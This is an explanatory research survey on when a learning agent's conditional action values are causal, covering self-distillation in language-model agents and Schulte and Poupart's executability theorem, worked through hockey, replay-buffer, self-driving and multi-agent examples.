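### Language-model agents

People leave things they know out of what they write, so a language model trained on their text is in much the same position as the model with the two doors. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that lacks the information to identify who wrote a research paper and outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. Confident attributions in the training data usually came from people who knew, so once the name is in the text, the model may continue as if it were established. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm when the rest of the conversation reveals the missing facts, and more when it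 is ambiguous.

Few experiments directly test for this error in language-model agents. A direct test would hide from the model a fact that the experts in its training data had used, then compare what the model infers from an expert's action with what it infers from its own identical action. The closest experiments from 2025 and 2026 vary either the hidden information or the model's past outputs, but not both.

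*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) describes on-policy self-distillation, in which one model serves as both student and teacher. The student attempts a problem from the question alone, while the teacher also gets information hidden from the student, such as a reference solution. At every word, training moves the student's prediction towards the teacher's. This is close to counterfactual teaching, since the teacher responds to the student's own attempt.

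*Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) reports that students who saw only the question wrote phrases such as "the given solution". These phrases could come from a delusion or from correct updating. If the teacher mentions its solution whatever the solution is, a faithful copy will do the same. Confidence also passes from teacher to student. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026), seeing the solution reduced one model's average uncertainty about the next word by 43%, and students became more certain after self-distillation although they saw no solution.

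Feedback on the student's own attempts can also remove the false inference without teaching anything. *PAST* (2026) proves this with a puzzle solved by any string of identical binary digits. With ten digits, a student that tosses a coin for each one succeeds once in 512 attempts on average. The teacher sees the last digit of the student's attempt and repeats it throughout, so it always succeeds. The student's earlier digits carry no information about the last one, so the teacher's advice, averaged over what it might have seen, is to toss a coin. The student therefore doesn't change. Cloning the teacher's own answers would have worked here, because the student would have learned to repeat its first digit.

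Results on practical tasks are mixed. *CEPO* (2026) found that two self-distillation methods left models worse than no training on four of five benchmarks, and attributed this to leaked information. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tested 16 kinds of extra information on three agent benchmarks. Information that helped the teacher didn't necessarily help the student, though well-chosen information could improve on reinforcement learning alone. A review, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), considers extra information safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it sees when tested, which is roughly action sufficiency.

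In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) varied the model's past outputs instead. Their models kept a running total of numbers from a list that stayed visible throughout. The researchers replaced some earlier answers with wrong ones and measured accuracy on the hundredth turn. Very large models were almost perfect when the earlier answers were right, so the length of the record wasn't the main problem, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Deleting earlier turns improved accuracy. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The task hides no facts about the numbers, so this is only indirect evidence. The models may have inferred from the mistakes that the writer was prone to making them.

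Results from bandit games are similar. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave models a history of random choices among ten buttons, with one choice repeated up to 100 times. A model with 2 billion parameters picked the most frequent button 96% of the time, and one with 27 billion did so 14% of the time. An expert's most frequent choice would probably be a good one, so the small model may have been treating the random choices as an expert's, or it may just have been copying. Training the models on the rewards from their own choices made them explore more, though still less than they should. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) found that models trained this way lost less overall than the original model but were more likely to abandon the best arm permanently.

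## When a reinforcement learner's conditional values are causal (2024–2025)

Most reinforcement learning programs learn from their own actions rather than by copying an expert. They act, record what happens, and estimate the value of each action from the rewards that follow it. The standard equations use ordinary conditional probabilities, with no do-operator, yet programs that use them often learn to act well. Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues remarked in 2021 that a program learning about the policy it is currently following in effect estimates interventional probabilities. Schulte and Poupart set out to prove this and to find out which other kinds of learning it applies to.

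In their 2024 preprint, Schulte and Poupart argued that conditional probabilities are causal in online learning, because an agent that learns from its own experience knows what caused its actions. In the 2025 journal version, which has a new title, they say the key factor is whether the learner could execute the policy that produced the data, which requires the learner to observe everything that policy used. The preprint had already defined such policies, but it made online learning the main case. The later test is more useful because some offline learners pass it and some online learners fail it.

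### Hidden states, beliefs and action values

The state of the environment has a part the learner observes, o, and a hidden part, z. Let h be the history, which contains every observation so far and every earlier action. A policy π is executable for the learner if, at every step,

π(a | h, z) = π(a | h)

Learning the hidden state then doesn't help someone who already knows the history predict the next action. "Shoot when close to the goal and healthy" is executable for a hockey player who can feel their own health, but not for a coach who doesn't know the player's health.

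A belief state, b, gives the probability of each possible hidden state, given the history. Suppose a healthy player's shot from close range always beats an unfit goalkeeper and never beats a fit one. The player initially assigns probability 1/2 to the goalkeeper being unfit, and a single save reduces this to 0. A policy that depends on this belief is still executable, because the goalkeeper's fitness affects the belief only through shots the player has seen.

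After an action a and a new observation o′, the learner updates its belief by

b′(z′) ∝ P(o′ | z′, o, a) × Σ P(z′ | z, o, a) × b(z)

where the sum runs over the hidden states z that were possible before the action. The formula contains no term for how likely the policy was to choose a in each hidden state. As in counterfactual teaching, that term cancels, because an executable policy gives it the same value for every z.

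The action value Q(o, b, a) is the expected total reward from doing a now and following a given policy afterwards:

Q(o, b, a) = E[R | o, b, a] + γ × Σ P(o′ | o, b, a) × V(o′, b′)

V(o, b) = Σ π(a | o, b) × Q(o, b, a)

Here V is the value of being in a situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Replacing a with do(a) in the same equations gives the interventional action value.

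Action sufficiency means that the learner observes every direct cause of the action, counting the agent's own beliefs as observed. Schulte and Poupart show that this is equivalent to executability in their graphs if every arrow into the action makes a real difference to it. Under this condition, knowing the hidden state would improve a prediction made from the learner's observations exactly when some hidden variable is a direct cause of the action.

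### From single rewards to long-run values

Pearl's rule 2 does most of the work in the proof. If o and b include every direct cause of the action, then for anything y that the action might affect,

P(y | o, b, a) = P(y | o, b, do(a))

If y is the reward, the expected immediate rewards agree. If y is the next observation and the next hidden state together, the transitions agree, and so do the learner's beliefs after the next observation.

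Working backwards from the last step shows that the long-run values are also equal. At the last step there is no future, so the action value is the expected reward, which is the same whether the action is observed or set by intervention. One step earlier, the action value depends on the expected reward, the probabilities of the next observations and the values of the next situations. These are all the same in both cases, so the action values are too, and the argument repeats back to the first step. If the task never ends and γ is below 1, the conditional and interventional values solve the same equation, which has only one solution, so they are equal.

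This backward calculation is a step-by-step version of Robins's g-formula, and executability guarantees the sequential ignorability that the formula requires. The learner doesn't need the causal graph, as long as its observations include whatever the policy responded to.

The proof also needs positivity, since a conditional value is undefined for an action the policy never takes. Exploration provides it, commonly through the ε-greedy method, in which the agent chooses a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise the action it currently estimates to be best.

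Exploration complicates the definition of action sufficiency, because the random number that selects an action is a direct cause of it, but the learner doesn't observe that number. So when Schulte and Poupart represent randomness explicitly, they allow the action to have a hidden cause as long as that cause affects nothing else. A random number generator usually meets this condition, but not if a predictor can see the number.

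Gonzalez-Soto and Orihuela Espina (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning is not a Causal problem*, had argued that reinforcement learning as currently formulated isn't causal, even though it concerns an agent taking actions. They compare this to different mathematical structures sharing the same underlying set. Bareinboim and colleagues, by contrast, call causal knowledge indispensable and treat online learning within their causal framework. The theorem is consistent with both views, because an online learner can estimate the effects of its actions with equations that contain no causal terms, but trusting those estimates depends on a causal claim about where the actions came from.

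### The player and the coach

The hockey example from the first section shows how an error about one shot spreads to longer plans. Write each condition as 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. Then

goal = healthy × close × shoots × (goalkeeper unhealthy)

The player and the goalkeeper are each healthy with probability 1/2, and their health doesn't change during the attack. The player shoots exactly when healthy and close to the goal. A shot ends the attack, whether or not it goes in. If the player holds the puck instead, the team stays close with probability 1/2 and otherwise loses its chance. A goal is worth 1, and later goals count as much as immediate ones.

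A healthy player close to the goal scores with probability 1/2 by shooting. Holding the puck and shooting at the next opportunity is worth 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

For the coach, who sees only the distance to the goal, a shot is worth 1/2 by conditioning but 1/4 by intervention, as before. Suppose the coach wants to evaluate a simple rule that the team could follow without knowing anyone's health, which is to toss a coin whenever a player is close and shoot on heads. Let V be the value of being close under this rule. With probability 1/2 the player shoots, and with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 the player holds the puck and is still close, which is worth V again. So

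V = 1/2 × (value of a shot) + 1/4 × V

| | Value of a shot | Value of being close under the coin-toss rule |
|---|---|---|
| Health hidden, by conditioning | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Health hidden, by intervention | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Player known to be healthy, by either method | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The coach's figure of 1/3 is correct for healthy players, but the coach has applied it to everyone. The value for unhealthy players is 0, and the average of the two is 1/6.

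In 1,200 attacks that begin close to the goal, the 600 healthy players in the records would shoot at once and score 300 goals. The coach, using conditioning, would expect the coin-toss rule to raise this to 400, but it would reduce it to 200, because healthy players would sometimes waste a chance and unhealthy players would gain nothing by shooting.

To get 1/3, the coach must also treat "close" as the whole state and learn nothing from a player's decision to hold the puck. A coach who knew the players' rule would realise that anyone holding the puck near the goal was unhealthy. Conditioning on this as well gives 1/4, the value the recorded players achieved with their own rule. That is still too high for the coin toss, because holding the puck would no longer be a sign of poor health.

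In Schulte and Poupart's slides for a talk, the coach expects the team to score on 50% of its shots, but it scores on only 25%. The confounded estimate then leads to a second mistake, because the coach concludes that these players are worse than those in the records.

If the records included health, the coach could confirm that a healthy player's shot is worth 1/2. The coach still couldn't learn the value of an unhealthy player's shot (0) or of a healthy player's decision to hold the puck near the goal (1/4), because the records contain no examples of either. Those two values come from the stated rules of the example. A player who sometimes tried the other option would learn both.

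Given the rules, the coach could calculate the interventional value of a shot by averaging over health, as with the lesion groups. Schulte and Poupart find it unclear when an offline learner could do this, because it requires data on a variable the learner can't see. They suggest that the player, who can see it, might do the calculation and tell the coach the result.

If health affected only the decision to shoot and not the chance of scoring, a shot would be worth 1/2 both by conditioning and by intervention. The coach would then have nothing to correct, but still couldn't execute the player's rule.

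### Which kinds of learning qualify

In on-policy learning, a program evaluates the policy it is using to act, so it can execute that policy. Many programs also keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps that they still learn from after their policy has changed. The buffer mixes data from many versions of the policy, but every version chose actions using observations that the learner also had. Schulte and Poupart therefore count this kind of learning as safe too.

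The theorem covers the probabilities of the next reward and the next observation, and the values calculated from them. It doesn't mean that a program can average the total rewards of old episodes to estimate an action's value. Suppose a task has two steps, and the first action, left or right, makes no difference. An early version of the program goes left 20% of the time and succeeds at the second step 30% of the time. A later version goes left 80% of the time and succeeds 70% of the time. If the buffer holds equal numbers of episodes from each version, 62% of the episodes that began with left succeeded, compared with 38% of those that began with right, only because the better version went left more often.

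A learner that works step by step avoids this mistake. It learns that left and right lead to the same situation, then values that situation by what its current policy would do there. The policy version is a hidden cause of the first action, but it affects the immediate outcome only through that action. Over a whole episode, it also affects the later actions, so it confounds the relationship between the first action and the total reward.

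Full observability is also sufficient, because if no part of the state is hidden, every policy that depends on the state is executable, no matter who followed it. Schulte and Poupart give the example of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program first trained on recorded games between masters. In Go, the board shows everything about the position. The distinction between steps and totals still applies, since strong players may favour certain moves and also win more games whatever they play. In that case, the share of games won after a move partly reflects the strength of the players who tend to choose it.

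An offline learner can also know more than the agent that produced the data. Suppose the coach can see both players' health, while the hockey player doesn't know the goalkeeper's. For a healthy player close to the goal, a shot is worth 1 against an unfit goalkeeper and 0 against a fit one, whether the coach conditions on the shot or intervenes on it. The preprint's main condition required the learner and the agent in the data to have the same observations, so it doesn't cover this case. The journal version's condition does, because the coach could follow the player's rule.

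The remaining case is offline data from an agent that used something the learner can't see. Schulte and Poupart adapt an example in which a driving program learns from drone footage that shows where all the cars are but not their tail lights. The recorded drivers braked when the tail lights in front of them came on, and whether the car in front slows down also affects the chance of a collision. A program that learned by driving would see the lights and could use the drivers' rule, but one that learns from the footage can't see them, so its estimates of the effect of braking may be wrong.

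Confounding requires both that other people chose the actions and that they responded to something the learner can't see. If the learner chose the actions using its own observations, hidden variables don't cause confounding. *Causal Learning and Reasoning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Briglia, 2026) lists partial observability among the conditions in which standard methods often struggle. Like the robot arm's unfamiliar blocks, partial observability makes learning harder but doesn't by itself make conditional values differ from interventional ones.

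### What would have happened otherwise

Schulte and Poupart also ask which questions about alternative actions a learner can answer from conditional probabilities. A what-if question concerns a different action before the outcome is known, such as "The player held the puck. What if they had taken a shot?" A hindsight question is asked with the outcome known, as in "The player passed and the team failed to score. What if they had taken a shot?"

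In the coach's what-if question, a shot by a player who held the puck near the goal would have had no chance, because that player must have been unhealthy. A shot's probability of scoring is thus 1/2 for players who chose to shoot, 0 for players who chose not to, and 1/4 if someone orders every player to shoot. As in the casino, the effect of an order is an average over people with different intentions.

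If the learner observes every direct cause of the action, these differences disappear. The action taken then gives no further information about the hidden state, so the answer to the what-if question is the ordinary conditional value of the alternative action. Such a learner therefore also gains nothing by recording its intention before acting. The result holds only if the evidence includes no effects of the action, so it doesn't extend to hindsight.

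Suppose a healthy player near the goal holds the puck, and the team scores a moment later. The goalkeeper must have been unfit, so an earlier shot would certainly have gone in. Before the goal, the player could have given that shot only a 1/2 chance of scoring. Knowing that the goalkeeper is unfit also raises the value of holding the puck from 1/4 to 1/2, because the only remaining risk is losing the chance to shoot.

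To answer the question, one has to know what would have stayed the same if the action had been different. An agent can't learn this from observed frequencies, even if it experiments freely. Suppose that a shot and a pass each lead to a goal half of the time, and that the player faces a new goalkeeper in every attack. It may be that an unfit goalkeeper stops neither and a fit one stops both, or that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. After a failed pass, a shot would have had no chance of scoring in the first case and a 1/2 chance in the second. Experiments that try one action per attack give the same frequencies in both cases, so the answer has to come from a causal model.

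Schulte and Poupart find it unclear how hindsight could help an agent choose actions, since the outcome isn't known when the decision is made. They cite a 2024 suggestion by Sun and colleagues to use hindsight to create more training data. Sun and colleagues use a causal model to infer from a recorded step what would have happened under another action in the same circumstances, and the learner also trains on the result. They found that this sped up learning.

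### Whether an agent is transparent to itself

In the preprint, Schulte and Poupart's argument about online learning depends on the briefly stated premise that an agent is "transparent to itself", so it knows the causes of its own actions. This premise is more plausible for a computer program than for a person, but it can still fail in several ways.

A reinforcement learner's conditional values can differ from the causal ones when its replay buffer omits information that it used to choose actions. Suppose a player checks their health before the match, remembers it, and then shoots from close range with probability 0.9 if healthy and 0.1 if not. The replay buffer stores the distance, action and result of each step, but not the player's health. In the buffer, 90% of the close-range shots came from a healthy player, so a close-range shot appears to be worth 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45. If the decision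 to shoot did not depend on health, the shot would be worth 1/4. The player is in the same position as the coach, even though all of the data come from the player's own actions.

This is consistent with the theorem, which requires the learner to condition on its belief state as well as its current observation. Many programs keep something like a belief state in the internal memory of a neural network, and the records have to include that memory or the history that produced it. By the propensity theorem, storing the probability of each choice is also enough. Here, shots that the player took with probability 0.9 score half the time, and shots taken with probability 0.1 never score.

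The conditional and causal values can also differ when somebody else changes the agent's action. Suppose a self-driving car has a safety driver who can see hazards that the car's sensors miss. One stretch of road in 100 has such a hazard, and the driver always brakes for it. If the log records only what the car finally did, it contains no crashes from driving on. Without the safety driver, driving on would lead to a crash on 1% of stretches. The car gathered its data online, and its own program made nearly all of the decisions, but the safety driver made the decision on every stretch where driving on would have caused a crash.

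Recording the program's proposals as well as the car's actions solves part of the problem. The average result after the program proposes to drive on is then the correct value of making that proposal with a safety driver in the car. We can't tell from this average what would happen if nobody were there to overrule the program.

A teacher with extra sensors creates a similar difficulty if it sometimes takes control. Suppose a program in the coach's position orders 100 shots from close range, and 25 go in. It then adds 300 shots from the expert players' records, of which 150 went in. The combined rate is 175/400, or about 0.44, compared with a true value of 0.25. After 10,000 shots of its own, the rate would fall to about 0.26, so more experience corrects the error slowly. The error disappears immediately if the program labels each action with who chose it and estimates the value of its own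 shots separately.

The teacher's records can still be useful. Schulte and Poupart describe a method by Zhang and Bareinboim that uses them only to set lower and upper limits on an action's value. In the expert players' records, half of the players who reach close range shoot, and half of those shots go in. If everyone at close range shot, the scoring rate would therefore be between 1/4 and 3/4, depending on how often the players who didn't shoot would have scored. A program that explores by trying whichever action might turn out best can start with these limits instead of 0 and 1.

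A teacher who only gives advice or feedback doesn't cause this problem, because the student's own observations still determine its actions, as in the DAgger tests by Swamy and colleagues.

Other learners in the environment can also undermine the premise. Suppose two programs each choose left or right at every step and earn 1 if they match. Each goes left 90% of the time in the first half of training and right 90% of the time in the second half, and their choices are independent within each half. In a buffer covering all of training, 90% of one program's left choices come from the first half, so going left matched the partner 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. If an outside intervention had made the program go left throughout training, it would have matched 50% of the time, and if it goes left now, it will match 10% of the time.

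The time of each choice is a common cause of both programs' behaviour. When a program learns alone in an unchanging environment, its policy version affects only its own actions, so omitting the version from the records doesn't distort step-by-step estimates. Here, the policy version also indicates what the partner was doing. Recording the time makes the conditional and interventional values agree within each half of training, though old data would still poorly predict what the partner does now.

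Building on Schulte and Poupart's result, Briglia considers settings with several learners the hardest. In Briglia's experiments, each agent learned its own causal model and used it to rule out actions with poor expected results. This made learning faster and safer when the agents' interests only partly coincided. The gains were smaller when the agents had to cooperate closely, because each model left out the effects of the other agents' actions.

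The casino gamblers are the most direct challenge to the premise. They learn online because they choose and play the machines themselves, but their drunkenness influences both their choices and their chance of winning. Schulte and Poupart reply that a person may be unaware of what causes their intentions, but the interface of a computer program defines its possible inputs, and so the causes of its outputs. They think a learner with access to the program is unlikely to be unaware of those causes. They add that the idea of an agent being opaque to itself raises deep questions about free will and intentionality.

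The reply is convincing for a single program that logs all its inputs. It is less convincing for a system made of several parts, where the inputs are well defined but the part that learns may not receive everything that the part that acts responds to. Demski's robots were designed this way, and the player who discards their memory ends up this way by accident.

The gamblers are a counterexample to the preprint's claim that all online learning is unconfounded, but not to the journal version's theorem. Someone who doesn't know whether they are drunk can't deliberately follow the rule "lean towards the blinking machine when drunk and the other one when sober". The gamblers' usual behaviour therefore isn't executable from what they observe, so the theorem doesn't imply that their conditional values are causal.

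### The same condition as the tickle defence

Executability has the same form as the first step of the tickle defence, with the history in place of the agent's motives and the hidden state in place of the lesion. Someone who knows the history or the motives learns nothing more about the hidden variable from the action. The conditional and interventional values agree if, given what the agent knows, the choice makes no difference to any of the routes by which the hidden variable affects the outcome.

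The condition also fails in similar ways. The smoker who misreads a craving but acts on the real one resembles the player whose records omit what the player remembered. A lesion that pushes the hand towards the cigarettes resembles the safety driver, because both change the action while bypassing the agent's reasons. The gambler is similar to Lewis's partly rational person, who learns what they want only by seeing what they do. An agent certain of its choice has no conditional value for the alternative, just as a program that never explores has no data on alternative actions.

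Eells's case for the condition relied on a claim about how rational people choose and what they know about themselves. Critics could always describe a person for whom this claim was false, and it is hard to check by introspection. With a program, an engineer can instead list the inputs and rerun the policy on the stored records. If the records and the stored random numbers reproduce every logged action, no other information was needed to determine what the program did. The engineer would still have to check that the random numbers affected nothing besides the actions.

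Online learning also avoids much of the reference-class objection because a program's estimates come from its own choices, although earlier versions of the program that chose differently may have made some of those choices. The smoker, in contrast, has to decide whether statistics about other people apply to someone who has read them.

The two arguments also serve different purposes. Eells and Jeffrey wanted to show that a rational agent could reach the causal theorist's recommendations without using causal notions. Schulte and Poupart, citing causal decision theory, assume that the value of an action is its causal effect. They use the equality to explain why a program can estimate that effect with ordinary statistics, and to identify the data for which it can't.
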